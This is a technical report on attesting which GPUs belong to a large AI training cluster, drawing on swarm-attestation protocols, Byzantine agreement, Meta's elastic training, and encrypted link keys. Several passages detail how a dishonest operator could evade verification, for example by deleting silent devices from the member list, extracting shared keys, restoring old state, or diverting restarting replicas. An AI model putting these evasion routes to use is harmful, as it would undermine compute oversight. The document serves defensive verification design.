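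A yes/no result would be almost useless for a cluster of this size. At the lower failure rate from the previous section, 28 servers leave per day. Even if they returned after an hour on average, about 1.2 servers would be absent at any given time. If failures were independent, the chance that none was absent would be about 31%, so an honest cluster would fail more than two-thirds of its checks. With three-day repairs, about 85 servers would be absent on average and practically every check would fail. The LISA paper suggests running the yes/no version first and requesting more detail only after a failure, but here the verifier would nearly always need the detail.

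Counts are better, but they don't identify the absent GPUs, so the verifier can't match those GPUs to repair records. An operator could also let a spare server answer in place of a missing one, and the total would be correct. A list would show the new device's identity.

Random sampling has a similar limitation. Asokan and colleagues calculate that in a swarm of more than 100,000 devices, a sample of about 9% gives a result accurate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. A sample like this is useful for estimating how many GPUs are not responding, but in this cluster it would leave about 89,000 GPUs without individual results, and the margin of error would be 983 GPUs in either direction.

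The highest level of detail, a map of connections, would also help. If eight GPUs in one server don't respond, there may be a single cause, such as a failed network card, whereas failures across eight servers probably have separate causes. But the map has to be trustworthy. The LISA paper warns that the connections recorded in LISAα are unreliable because devices don't authenticate their parents, and the B300's unsigned switch routing creates a similar weakness.

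### The owner of the devices is the suspect

Swarm attestation protocols mostly defend against malware on devices the attacker does not own. SEDA trusts the operator and does not cover physical tampering or attacks that block communication. Asokan and colleagues exclude blocking attacks because an attacker usually wants to stay hidden, and in SEDA a silent device makes the whole swarm fail attestation. But an operator who diverts GPUs from a training cluster can hide the diversion by letting those GPUs go silent.

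An operator who also controls the membership list can hide a missing device even more easily by removing it from the list. If the operator removes D8 when it disappears, *s* drops from 8 to 7 and SEDA's counts of 6 and 6 pass. The verifier therefore needs its own copy of the list, one that the operator can't change without leaving a record.

Shared keys are another weakness. LISA and PADS, in their basic versions, use one secret key for the whole swarm, which is safe only if nobody can open a device and read the key. An owner who extracted it could sign for every device. In PADS, that owner could change an absent device's status from 11 to 10, and the verifier would count it as healthy. The owner could not clear a compromised device, because 00 is lower than 10 and the lower value wins. SEDA has separate keys for each pair of neighbours, but an owner who extracted D7's keys could still make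 D7 vouch for an absent D8.

SANA is more suitable in this respect because the devices that combine the signatures need not be trustworthy, and a physically compromised device can hide only its own condition. GPUs already have individual keys, so an owner would have to extract each absent GPU's key to fake its presence.

### Heartbeats and repairs

DARPA's method would raise frequent false alarms in a data centre. Suppose the alarm threshold is one hour, because tampering takes at least that long, and repair times follow an exponential distribution with an average of three days. About 99% of removed servers would then be absent for more than an hour, causing 28 to 79 false alarms a day in the 98,304-GPU cluster, depending on which failure rate is right. Raising the threshold to a full day would reduce the number to between 20 and 57, but would also give the owner almost a day to tamper with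 a server unnoticed. No threshold can reliably separate honest repairs from attacks, because the two can take the same amount of time.

In a data centre, the heartbeat records would also be under the potential attacker's control, because the owner has all the devices. In a swarm, a device's neighbours can notice its absence because the attacker has not captured them all.

If GPUs signed heartbeats with their own keys and sent them to a log that the verifier controls, the gap between two heartbeats would still give an upper limit on how long a GPU had been out of contact. With one heartbeat every five minutes, the log would receive about 330 messages a second from the whole cluster. A heartbeat shows only that a GPU is on and connected, so a GPU could keep sending them while running a forbidden workload.

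ERASMUS-style self-measurement might resolve more cases, because it could account for GPUs that were working but disconnected. It would require a clock and a measurement routine that the owner can't interfere with, and NVIDIA's procedure produces evidence only in response to a challenge. Even a complete set of records would not rule out diversion, because a GPU that spent three days on an undeclared training run with approved firmware would return with the same clean records as one left idle by a broken cable.

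## What distributed-systems theory says about agreeing on membership

Swarm protocols mostly start from a fixed list of devices. In a training cluster, the list changes whenever a server fails or returns, and machines can disagree about it while messages are late or lost. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for more than forty years, at first largely for distributed databases. They have proved limits on what a cluster can establish about its own membership. Their theorems also assume that only some of the machines are faulty, which is a poor description of a cluster with a single, possibly dishonest owner.

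### Crashes, lost messages and Byzantine faults

The mildest fault in this literature is the crash. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) defines a crash as when a process (a running program) works correctly, then stops early and does not recover. *Reaching Agreement on Processor Group Membership in Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Cristian, 1991) describes two communication faults. In an omission failure, a message never arrives, and in a performance failure, it arrives after an agreed time limit.

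A component with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. The fault doesn't require malice. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), name software bugs and operator mistakes as causes alongside attacks.

All of these faults occur in GPU clusters. A dead GPU is a crash fault, a cut cable causes omissions, and an overloaded host may return a valid report after the deadline. Silent data corruption is an unintentional Byzantine fault. A GPU that its owner has diverted to a secret job is also Byzantine, but the verifier observes only an omission.

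### A slow machine looks like a dead one

An asynchronous network has no upper limit on how long a message or a computation can take. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that machines in such a network can't be guaranteed to reach agreement if just one of them might stop without warning, even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

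Their proof concerns a very simple task. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and all working processes that decide must decide on the same value. Both outcomes must be possible, which rules out the trivial protocol that always chooses 0. Fischer and colleagues call a state of the system "bivalent" if it could still lead to either outcome. The argument has three steps:

1. **Some starting state is bivalent.** Suppose every starting state had a fixed outcome. Arrange these states so that neighbours differ in the input of only one process. Somewhere a state that must lead to 0 sits next to one that must lead to 1. If the process that differs is dead from the start, the others can't see its input and will decide the same way in both cases. So at least one of the two outcomes was not fixed.
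2. **The system can stay bivalent after any given message arrives.** Suppose the delivery of a certain message to process *p* always settled the outcome. Then there would be two states, one step apart, in which its delivery leads to 0 and to 1 respectively. If another process takes the step between them, the order of the step and the delivery makes no difference, so a state fixed at 0 would lead to one fixed at 1. If *p* itself takes the step, let *p* pause. The other processes must still decide, because *p* might be dead. When *p* resumes, its delayed steps could lead to either outcome, although the others have already decided. Both cases are contradictions.
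3. **Repeating the second step postpones the decision forever.** Every message arrives eventually and every process keeps running, yet nobody decides.

The proof constructs an endless run in which no process fails. The possibility of a failure alone can prevent agreement, because the other processes can't tell whether a silent process has died or is slow.

Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing rather than claiming that agreement is impossible in practice. They also gave a protocol for an easier case in which some processes are dead at the start but none dies later. The protocol works if more than half of the processes are alive. The live processes report which others they have heard from and use these reports to identify a single core group that contains a majority. For 98,304 GPUs, the core group would have at least 49,153 members, but it could still leave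 out working GPUs.

Most real systems use time limits. Chandra and Toueg analyse these as failure detectors, which keep a list of processes they suspect have crashed. In their example, each process regularly sends an "alive" message. If process *q*'s message is late, process *p* adds *q* to its list. If the message then arrives, *p* removes *q* and allows it more time in future. If a majority of processes work correctly, a detector can make many mistakes and still support agreement. A wrong suspicion may delay the decision, but it can't cause two working processes to decide differently.

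The same paper covers a task closer to attestation, in which every working process must deliver either a message from a given sender or a notice that the sender is faulty. A process may deliver the notice only if the sender really is faulty. Chandra and Toueg state that this requires a detector that never suspects a working process. The weaker detectors they consider are not enough, even if at most one process can crash. A collective attestation that declared a silent GPU broken would be a notice of this kind. Without reliable limits on delay, the cluster can truthfully report only that no valid answer arrived by the deadline, which is roughly what "unknown" means in PADS.

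### Membership as a numbered series of views

Group membership protocols maintain a list of working machines as machines fail and return. *Failure Detection vs Group Membership* uses the standard term "view" for each successive version of the list. In Birman and Joseph's *Exploiting Virtual Synchrony in Distributed Systems* (1987), although the underlying events are less orderly, failures, recoveries and messages to the group appear to happen synchronously, which makes it easier to write programs that share work among the members.

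Cristian gives every group a unique identifier and requires any two working members of the same group to have the same list of members. If two of them move on to a new group, it must be the same group for both. Cristian also sets time limits for admitting a new machine and for removing a failed one.

In his simplest protocol, members broadcast a "present" message at scheduled checks, spaced *π* apart, and each broadcast takes at most *Δ*. If delays inside the machines are negligible, a machine that fails just after one check misses the next, and the others learn of the failure within *π* + *Δ*. A new machine needs at most 2*Δ* to join, because it broadcasts a request and then waits for everyone's "present" messages. With illustrative values of five minutes for *π* and ten seconds for *Δ*, the group would remove a failed machine within 5 minutes 10 seconds and admit a new one within 20 seconds.

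Cristian also shows that it takes at least *n* messages to confirm that a group of *n* machines is unchanged. With fewer, at least one machine would send nothing, and the protocol could either miss that machine's failure or expel it while it was still working. A verifier can combine the evidence from many GPUs, but each GPU still has to contribute some.

The identifiers let members reject messages from a machine that has been removed but still acts as a member. Suppose a slow server belongs to group 7, and the others form group 8 without it. When the server next sends a message, it still carries the number 7, so members of group 8 discard it. Cristian also suggests recording each machine's recent join times to spot a "frequent joiner", which in a GPU cluster would often be what Meta calls a lemon node.

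These guarantees depend on limits on message delay. *On the impossibility of group membership* (1996) proves that in an asynchronous system with crash failures, no protocol can solve the version of the problem that allows only one current group. This holds even if the protocol may remove or kill working processes that it wrongly suspects of having crashed.

Chandra and Toueg explain that Isis, a toolkit for building distributed programs, forced a process wrongly suspected of crashing out of all its groups, so other programs could not distinguish it from one that had crashed. The time limit for suspecting a process had to be generous (more than ten seconds in the version they describe), because every mistake removed a working process. This approach does not suit a verifier that only removes a GPU's serial number from a list, because the GPU can still compute and its owner may want to keep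 it running.

### How large a majority has to be

When some machines may send false messages, a simple majority may not be enough. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) describe the problem with a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one may be a traitor. Suppose lieutenant A receives "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant B tells A that the order was "retreat". If B is the traitor, A must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent different orders, A and B must act alike. A has the same information in both cases, so A must attack in both. But when the commander is the traitor, B has received "retreat" and must retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

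Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that a system generally needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* faulty ones. Digital signatures reduce this to 2*f* + 1, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. The commander can still sign two different orders, so the lower number depends on a limit on message delays, which gives the lieutenants time to compare signed orders before acting.

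In an asynchronous network, the minimum comes from the overlap between quorums. A quorum here is the number of signatures that a statement needs in order to stand. Suppose a cluster has *n* nodes and a new view stands once *q* of them have signed it. If two different versions of view 8 both gather *q* signatures, there are 2*q* signatures from only *n* nodes, so at least 2*q* − *n* nodes must have signed both. An honest node signs only one version. If at most *f* nodes are faulty, two versions can't both stand as long as

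2*q* − *n* > *f*, or equivalently *q* > (*n* + *f*)/2.

The quorum must also be reachable when the faulty nodes send nothing, so *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can be met only if (*n* + *f*)/2 < *n* − *f*, which simplifies to *n* > 3*f*. The smallest cluster that tolerates one faulty node therefore has four nodes and a quorum of three. Any two quorums in that cluster share at least two nodes, at least one of which is not faulty.

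Tolerating Byzantine faults need not be slow. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), Castro and Liskov built a replicated file service that was only 3% slower than the ordinary version. Such systems can't tolerate more than a third of their members being Byzantine if every component is untrusted. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues overcome this limit in *Attested Append-Only Memory* (2007) by putting a small trusted log in each machine.

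*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduces the trusted part to a key and a counter that never goes down. The trusted part can sign only one statement for each counter value. If a vote on view 8 must use counter value 8, a node can't vote for two versions of view 8, even if all its other software is malicious. Two quorums with any node in common then can't support different versions, so *q* only has to exceed *n*/2. Since *q* still can't be larger than *n* − *f*, the requirement becomes *n* > 2*f*.

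| Trusted part in each node | Quorum for a single history | Fewest nodes for *f* Byzantine faults | With one faulty node |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | More than (*n* + *f*)/2 | 3*f* + 1 | 3 of 4 must sign |
| Counter and key | More than *n*/2 | 2*f* + 1 | 2 of 3 must sign |

*TNIC* (2025) moves this protection into the network card, so it works with any type of CPU. In a GPU cluster, this may be easier than adding a counter to every accelerator. An ordinary GPU report includes the verifier's nonce but does not number the device's statements.

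### Two halves that both claim to be the cluster

Suppose a network fault splits a cluster of 98,304 GPUs, all members of view 7, into halves of 49,152. Under Cristian's protocol, each half stops receiving messages from the other and forms a new group without it. Every member of both groups then attests successfully, so the verifier receives two fully attested membership statements, each presented as the successor to view 7.

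Cristian acknowledges that although his protocols always respond within a known time, members' views can diverge if the network splits. Asynchronous protocols can avoid this by letting a group work only if it has a majority, but they can't guarantee an answer by any particular time. He left open whether one protocol could always be consistent and also fast whenever the network is working well.

With a majority rule, a successor to view 7 needs 49,153 signatures from the members of view 7. Neither half has enough, so neither can form view 8 until the connection returns. If the split were 60,000 to 38,304, the larger part could continue. The rule works only if the verifier counts signatures against the old list. Otherwise, each half could first delete the other half's GPUs from the list, as the operator did with D8 in SEDA, and then have a majority of the shorter list.

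A simple majority is not enough if some GPUs sign for both sides. If 984 GPUs do so, about 1% of the cluster or all the GPUs in 123 servers, and the other 97,320 split evenly, each side has 48,660 honest signatures plus the same 984 dishonest ones. Each side's total of 49,644 is enough to form its own view 8. That total is exactly (*n* + *f*)/2, so a quorum of 49,645 would prevent both sides from forming one. Trusted counters would also prevent this, because the 984 GPUs could each sign only once.

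When a network divides, both halves of a cluster sometimes have good reason to continue. *Extended Virtual Synchrony* allows all parts of a divided network to keep operating. If each half of a training cluster holds full copies of the model, both could keep training. A verifier could accept this if the record shows two groups with different names, but it should not accept two groups that both claim to be the original cluster.

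### When one owner controls every vote

The quorum rules above assume a value for *f*, but a verifier has little basis for choosing one when a single company owns every machine. If the owner is honest, *f* counts only accidental faults and is probably small. If the owner cheats and controls what the machines sign, *f* equals *n*, so the requirement *n* > 3*f* cannot be met. A quorum of 49,645 signatures is then no stronger evidence than one statement from the owner.

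The owner also controls the network. Fischer and colleagues' proof depends on messages arriving in an order chosen so that the processes never decide. Such an order is unlikely to continue for long by chance in a real data centre, but an owner could impose it deliberately. An owner can also exceed any delay limit by unplugging a cable, so a verifier can't rely on the timing assumptions that Cristian's protocol requires.

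Even accidental faults may not stay below a third of the machines. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post on Castro and Liskov's work of the same name, warns that writing several versions of the same software, so that a single error affects only some replicas, is difficult and not always effective because developers tend to make similar mistakes. A GPU cluster usually has far less variety, with thousands of identical chips running the same firmware, so one flaw in the signing component could affect all of them at once.

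Votes become useful again if the verifier can trust the signing component separately from the rest of the machine. In a patent on trusted counters, Douceur, Levin and colleagues call a component trusted if its host computer can neither change nor observe its contents except through set procedures. If a GPU's security processor meets this standard, the owner can block messages to it but can't decide what it signs. The faulty nodes are then those whose security processors the owner has broken into. If breaking in requires physically opening each chip, the cost may keep *f* small. A software attack that works on every chip would remove this limit.

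A vote would still say nothing about why a GPU is missing. At most, it shows that the signing components accepted the same list.

### A log kept by the verifier

Numbered views remain useful even when the verifier doesn't trust the owner. If every attestation report is tied to a view number, the owner can't present a report from view 7 as evidence about view 8. For this to work, the trusted part of the device must include the number in what it signs. The verifier can also put the number in the nonce, which it already chooses.

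If the cluster's own software issues the view numbers, its counter has to survive restarts. Parno, Lorch and colleagues explain in *Memoir* (2011) that even if a program's stored state is protected from tampering, the program may go wrong if someone restores an older, genuine copy. Suppose an owner saves the membership program's state at view 7, issues a view 8 that includes a certain server, and then restores the saved state. The program could then issue a second view 8 that omits the server, and both versions would carry valid signatures. A hardware counter that can't go backwards would prevent the second one. If the verifier also requires consecutive numbers, the owner can't hide a view by leaving it out.

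It is simpler for the verifier to keep the membership list, because the GPUs then don't need to agree on it among themselves. *From Set Membership to Group Membership* (Schiper and Toueg, 2003) treats group membership as a special case of agreeing on the contents of a set, whose elements could be anything. For attestation, the elements can be device identities in a log outside the cluster. If the cluster splits and both halves submit a view 8, the verifier accepts one and either rejects the other or records it as a separate group.

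Fischer and colleagues' theorem is about agreement among several processes, so it does not prevent a single log-keeper from setting a deadline and recording which GPUs met it. The log-keeper might still mark a slow GPU as absent, so it should be able to add a correction later. The owner's machines will need to agree on some things among themselves to keep the job running, and Meta has a consensus service for this, but the verifier does not have to rely on what they decide.

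The owner might worry that the verifier will alter the log. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* (Maniatis and Baker, 2003) proposes a design in which the keeper of a log publishes a short digest that commits the keeper to the log's contents and their order. An owner who has kept earlier digests can tell if the verifier later changes or deletes an entry.

Byzantine agreement is more useful among verifiers than among GPUs, because verifiers can have different owners. Four log servers run by four governments could tolerate one dishonest government, as could three servers with trusted counters. Two rival states could not settle a dispute by voting, but each could keep a copy of the log and compare digests with the other. This would reveal any disagreement, though not necessarily who caused it.

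### A single history can leave half the cluster unobserved

A quorum that prevents two histories may still leave many GPUs unobserved. In the split cluster, 49,645 signatures were enough to guarantee a single view 8 with up to 984 faulty GPUs. The other 48,659 GPUs did not have to sign, and by Shavit's figure they could train his projected trillion-parameter model in about 30 days.

Planning for more faulty nodes does not solve this. Without trusted counters, a cluster of this size can tolerate at most 32,767 Byzantine GPUs, which requires a quorum of 65,536. The remaining 32,768 GPUs need not sign, and they are enough to train the same model in about 45 days.

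A majority rule also lets a cluster shrink quickly. If each new view needs only a bare majority of the previous one, the membership list can go from 98,304 GPUs to 49,153, then 24,577, 12,289 and 6,145. After these four valid changes there is still a single history, but about 94% of the original GPUs have left the list. The verifier therefore has to track the removed GPUs as well as the current members.

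To limit unobserved compute, the verifier has to start from the number of GPUs that may be missing. If *q* of the *n* declared members give valid reports, *n* − *q* are unobserved. Keeping this below 2% of the cluster requires valid reports from at least 96,338 GPUs. The right percentage is an evidentiary threshold that depends on how often honest hardware fails and how much hidden computation would matter, and the formula (*n* + *f*)/2 includes neither factor.

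## Treating each change of membership as a new attestation epoch

An attestation epoch is a period in which the attested list of members stays the same. Any change of membership starts a new epoch, which corresponds to a numbered view in a group membership protocol. Large training jobs already track membership in a similar way, because software that keeps a job running through failures has to establish at every step which machines are taking part.

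### How Meta's system drops and readmits a replica

Elastic training continues while members leave and join. Salpekar and colleagues built their version, Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP), around replicas, which are groups of accelerators that each hold a full copy of the model and train on their own share of the data. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas. With more, each failure would remove less capacity, but each GPU would have to store a larger piece of the model. The 12 groups in Meta's 98,304-GPU test were replicas, spread over four buildings.

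A training step takes about 20 seconds. Every replica uses its own data to compute gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's weights. GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different replicas then exchange gradients and add them up, so all replicas make the same adjustment. When a GPU fails, the system responds as follows:

1. The GPUs that expect data from the failed GPU stop waiting after 60 seconds.
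2. The failure may have interrupted the exchange, so that some GPUs in a replica have the full sum and others don't. Each replica's lead process asks all the others in its replica whether they have finished. If they all have, they apply the adjustment. Otherwise they discard their gradients and repeat the step. This resembles two-phase commit, a protocol in which no process acts until all are ready.
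3. At the start of the next step, each lead process reports its step number through a consensus service, which gives every replica the same answer. The replicas with the highest number, *n*, count as healthy and train step *n*.
4. Meanwhile, FT-HSDP finds replacements for the broken hardware in the failed replica and reboots all of that replica's GPUs.
5. The returning replica reports a number below *n*. While the healthy replicas train step *n*, it copies the state they had reached at the end of step *n* − 1. When they exchange gradients, it sends a gradient of zero.

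The zero leaves the sum unchanged. The returning replica started from the same weights as the others and receives the same sum, so it finishes step *n* in the same state without training on any data in that step. In Salpekar and colleagues' example, three replicas are about to train step 100 when a fourth reports step 96. The fourth copies the state from the end of step 99, contributes zero to the sum in step 100 and trains normally from step 101.

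When Meta's engineers first tested the membership check, using ordinary processors to imitate a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, it took 9 seconds, nearly half a training step. They reduced this to 700 milliseconds, and the latency was later the same on the real cluster.

FT-HSDP does not include attestation, and its consensus service tracks replicas rather than devices. If the operator swapped one server in a replica for another, the service would still report the replica as healthy, so a verifier needs a list of the individual devices. A returning replica receives the whole model before it contributes anything, so its devices should attest before they copy the state rather than waiting until they are about to send their first real gradient.

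### Other elastic systems

PyTorch's torchft library works in a similar way. According to Oracle, a coordination server called the Lighthouse lets surviving replicas continue when one dies and lets the dead one rejoin later. A copy of the library's documentation on Ecosyste.ms says torchft uses heartbeats at every step to check which workers are healthy. PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes training a model with a failure deliberately caused about every 15 seconds. If each of those failures started a new epoch, the epochs would be shorter than one of Meta's training steps.

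Google drops and restores TPUs in connected groups called "slices". According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), training continues at about 97% of full throughput while a failed slice recovers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives slice sizes of 64 to 2,048 chips on the older TPU v4. Google seems to remove a smaller share of the job at a time than Meta, which loses about 8% of its capacity when one of 12 replicas is out.

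*ElasWave* (2025) presents a system that also responds to slow devices and to a scheduler that takes chips away for other work. A healthy device can leave the job, so a record of its departure has to allow for reasons other than failure.

Attestation epochs would be hardest to apply to *Agora* (2026), a design for training over the internet on accelerators that can join without permission. Its replicas occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters and don't wait for one another, so they share no step at which a new epoch could begin. There is also no approved list of members to attest.

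### Leave records, join records and epoch statements

No published training system appears to keep attestation records for each membership change, so the format below is derived from FT-HSDP, numbered views and a log that the verifier keeps.

| Record | Contents | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave record | Device identities, last training step, time of last valid report, stated reason, hash of each device's previous record | The operator, then the log-keeper with the time of receipt |
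| Join record | Device identity, fresh attestation report, position in the cluster, public key for encrypted links, hash of the device's previous record | The device (its report), the operator (the position) and the verifier (the result) |
| Epoch statement | Epoch number, hash of the previous epoch statement, hashes of the new leave and join records, fingerprint of the full member list, first training step covered | The operator and the log-keeper |

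A leave record can't require the device's signature, because a failed GPU may be unable to sign. The stated reason for the departure is only the operator's claim, but the log-keeper's timestamp prevents the operator from inventing a departure and backdating it.

Let *M(k)* be the list of members in epoch *k*, *L(k)* the devices that leave at its start and *J(k)* those that join. The verifier can recompute each list from the last one:

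*M(k)* = (*M(k − 1)* \ *L(k)*) ∪ *J(k)*

If the operator deletes a silent device without filing a leave record, the recomputed list will not match the fingerprint in the epoch statement. SEDA had no such protection when the operator removed D8. The fingerprint can be the root of a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. With 98,304 members, an operator could prove to a third party that one device is on the list by supplying only 17 hashes, without revealing the other entries.

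The hashes link the records in two directions. Each epoch statement contains the hash of the one before, so nobody can alter epoch 7 without breaking epoch 8 and everything after it. The hashes of earlier device records let a verifier follow one chip through its absences. Joining devices can also endorse this history if the verifier builds it into the nonce. For epoch *k* it can use

*nonce* = *H*(*r*, *k*, *H(S(k − 1))*),

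where *r* is a fresh random number and *S(k − 1)* is the previous epoch statement. The random number keeps the report fresh, and the other two values tie it to one epoch of one history.

Suppose a server fails in epoch 7, when the cluster has 98,304 GPUs. Epoch 8 starts with 98,296. When a replacement server has attested, epoch 9 starts with 98,304 again, eight of them different. At one failure every 18 minutes, a cluster would go through up to 160 epochs a day.

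Part of the joining procedure already exists for cloud computing. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a certificate service for confidential virtual machines. The service checks each new member's attestation report, including evidence about any GPUs, and then issues a certificate that other members require before accepting a connection. The design treats the cloud operator's software as untrusted but assumes that whoever houses the machines won't attack the hardware, which a verifier can't assume about a prover.

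### Releasing link keys only to approved members

Records document which devices should be in the cluster, but they don't stop another device from connecting to it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose to enforce membership with encryption. In their design, each accelerator (or a small group) sits in a tamper-evident enclosure. A trusted chip called the guarantee processor controls the encryption of all data that enters or leaves. The processors form a cluster in seven steps:

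1. The operator declares a graph of which devices may send data to which others, with a unique identity for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It requests permission from an external governance system, which returns an approval certificate and the recipients' public keys. Alternatively, it finds the public keys in a local table and needs no approval.
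4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key separately with each approved recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and may check that the sender has approval too.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

The version with a governance system suits attestation epochs better, because the verifier's log can supply the approvals and the operator can't bypass it with an old table. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, or 0.5% for traffic over PCIe. Network switches that do calculations on passing data would have to decrypt it, so they would need their own guarantee processors and would have to be on the member list.

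If the guarantee processors are sound and no data can bypass them, this protocol would directly support the claim that no other device took part. One weakness that matters when devices join or leave is that each sender uses a single key for all its recipients, so a compromised recipient can read everything that sender transmits and forge messages from it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders could occasionally sign a hash of their past traffic with a private key, which would expose forgeries but not prevent eavesdropping.

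### Renewing the keys when a device leaves

None of the seven steps covers a device leaving the cluster. A device that leaves still holds the session key of every device that used to send it data. The following renewal procedure is again a derivation.

Suppose device A sends data to B, C and X under a key for epoch 7, and X stops responding. The epoch 8 statement omits X, so the governance system approves only B and C. A generates a new random key and encrypts it for B and C. Even if X is still running and can intercept A's traffic, it can't decrypt anything from epoch 8. B and C also delete the epoch 7 keys for A and X, so X can no longer send them messages in its own name or in A's.

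The new key has to be random, because if A computed it from the old key, X could do the same. All members should switch keys at the training step named in the epoch statement, so that data in transit does not become unreadable. Renewing the key also keeps a device that reboots with a reset counter from using the same nonce twice with its old key. Petrie and Aarne note that such reuse may reveal the key in AES-GCM, the encryption method they suggest.

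The amount of work depends on how many other GPUs each GPU sends to. If each of 98,304 GPUs sends to 30 others (an invented figure), renewing every key takes about 2.9 million encryptions, or 30 per GPU. If every GPU sent directly to every other, it would take 9.7 billion. Another option, which takes less work, is to renew only the keys that X held.

Renewal has limits. X keeps all the data it received before it left, and its old keys work until the other devices detect that it is gone, which takes about a minute with Meta's timeout. X can also join other excluded devices on a separate network. If the owner has extracted B's private key, X can get B's copy of each new session key.

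### Absent from the job but present for attestation

When one GPU fails, FT-HSDP removes its whole replica from the job. With 10 to 20 replicas, each replica is 5 to 10% of the cluster. In the 98,304-GPU test, the removed replica would have 8,192 GPUs, although a typical failure disables only one server with eight. The other 8,184 GPUs can't attest while they reboot, but they can attest before and after.

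A verifier that relied on the job's own membership service to count GPUs would therefore record about a thousand times as many absent as the failure itself took offline. A replica takes roughly ten minutes to rebuild, so at one failure every 18 minutes, some replica would be out more than half the time, and the verifier would have to tolerate its 8,192 missing GPUs. By Shavit's figure, that many GPUs could train his projected trillion-parameter model in about six months.

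It is better to keep two lists, one of devices that attest and one of devices that take part in each step:

| | Valid attestation | No valid attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in the step | Working member | Unverified device contributing to the model |
| Not taking part | Spare, or part of a restarting replica | Broken, disconnected or diverted device |

Only a change in the attestation list starts a new epoch. The step list can be a short log entry that names the replicas in each step, since the epoch statement already records which devices belong to each replica.

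Valid reports do not show that a restarting replica is idle. Each ten-minute rebuild leaves 8,184 healthy GPUs outside the job, and 80 rebuilds a day add up to about 4,500 GPU-days, compared with Shavit's figure of 3,640 for GPT-3. An operator could divert only part of this time to another job, because rebooting and loading software take up most of it. Link keys would not prevent this, because the GPUs in a replica already have approved links to one another, which the other job could use.

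### The load from attesting at every failure

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it takes to attest an Intel CPU and one H200 GPU together. The average over 100 runs was 1.16 seconds, or 1.18 seconds with a check of the application. These figures are probably optimistic. The verifier ran on the same machine, so there was no network delay, and it already had copies of Intel's certificates. The test also skipped an explicit check of Intel's signed evidence because the CPU was a pre-production model.

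Little's law applies to attestations in progress just as it does to absent servers. At one failure every 18 minutes, the load depends on who has to attest:

- If only the eight GPUs in a replacement server attest, the load is negligible. Even one after another, they need less than ten seconds.
- If the whole restarted replica attests, 8,192 GPUs do so every 18 minutes, or 7.6 per second. About nine attestations are in progress at a time.
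- If the whole cluster attests after each failure, the rate is 91 per second and about 107 are in progress.

Rebooted GPUs need new reports because whoever controls the host could have changed their firmware. The replica-wide case is therefore the realistic minimum. All three loads are manageable. Even if each attestation took ten seconds, attesting the whole cluster would keep only about 910 in progress on average. Bursts are a bigger problem, since thousands of rebooted GPUs would become ready at about the same time and each check may query NVIDIA's revocation service. The other replicas can keep training in the meantime, so attestation delays only the returning replica.

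### Short epochs or long ones

An operator could start a new epoch at every change, or collect changes for a fixed time and then start one epoch for all of them. The table assumes that 80 failures occur each day, that each failure removes one server, and that every member attests again at each epoch.

| New epoch | Epochs per day | Departed GPUs that still hold keys (average) | Average wait for a new device | Attestations in progress |
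|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every change | 160 | Under 1 | Seconds | 214 |
| Every hour | 24 | 13 | 30 minutes | 32 |
| Every day | 1 | 320 | 12 hours | 1 |

Long epochs reduce an attestation load that is already small, and they create two larger problems. With hourly epochs, a GPU can disappear for 40 minutes between attestations without leaving a gap in the record. New devices also have to wait for the next epoch, and a replica can't train while it is missing a server. A half-hour wait after each failure would leave 8,192 GPUs idle 80 times a day, wasting about 14% of the cluster.

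Spare servers would shorten the wait, because a spare that has already attested and is on the member list can take over before the next epoch. Meta already keeps a few GPUs on standby as replacements. At 80 failures a day, ten spare servers would run out in fewer than one hour in a thousand, if failures are independent and any spare can serve any replica. Meta's replicas each stay within one building or network zone, so every location would need its own spares.

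It is probably best to start a new epoch at every change without asking every member to attest again. Only joining and rebooted devices would need to attest immediately. Each of the others would attest about once a day, at a time the operator can't predict, which adds little more than one attestation per second across the cluster. The epoch statement would also have to include the age of each member's last report, because some configuration evidence would be a day or more old.

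### When a chip that cannot attest wants to join

Mixed clusters could be common for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building their safeguards into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would still matter for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total from when manufacturers start work. During that time, operators will want to combine compliant chips, which can attest and protect their links, with chips that can't.

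The simplest rule is to refuse any chip that can't attest. Under encrypted cluster formation this happens automatically, because a chip without an approved public key receives no session keys. But this rule would exclude a lot of useful hardware.

Another option is to treat everything that comes from such a chip as outside data. Petrie and Aarne worry that an operator could smuggle in the results of hidden computation as ordinary input, so they would require an auditor's explanation for outside data or impose a delay. Small amounts could enter without either if the system keeps a running total. These rules work for text but are poorly suited to gradients. An auditor can check whether people wrote a document, but the obvious way to check a gradient is to compute it again. A delay of a few seconds might hinder a hidden job that runs in parallel, but preventing an operator from feeding in an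 earlier job's results would require a delay of months, which is too long when a training step lasts 20 seconds.
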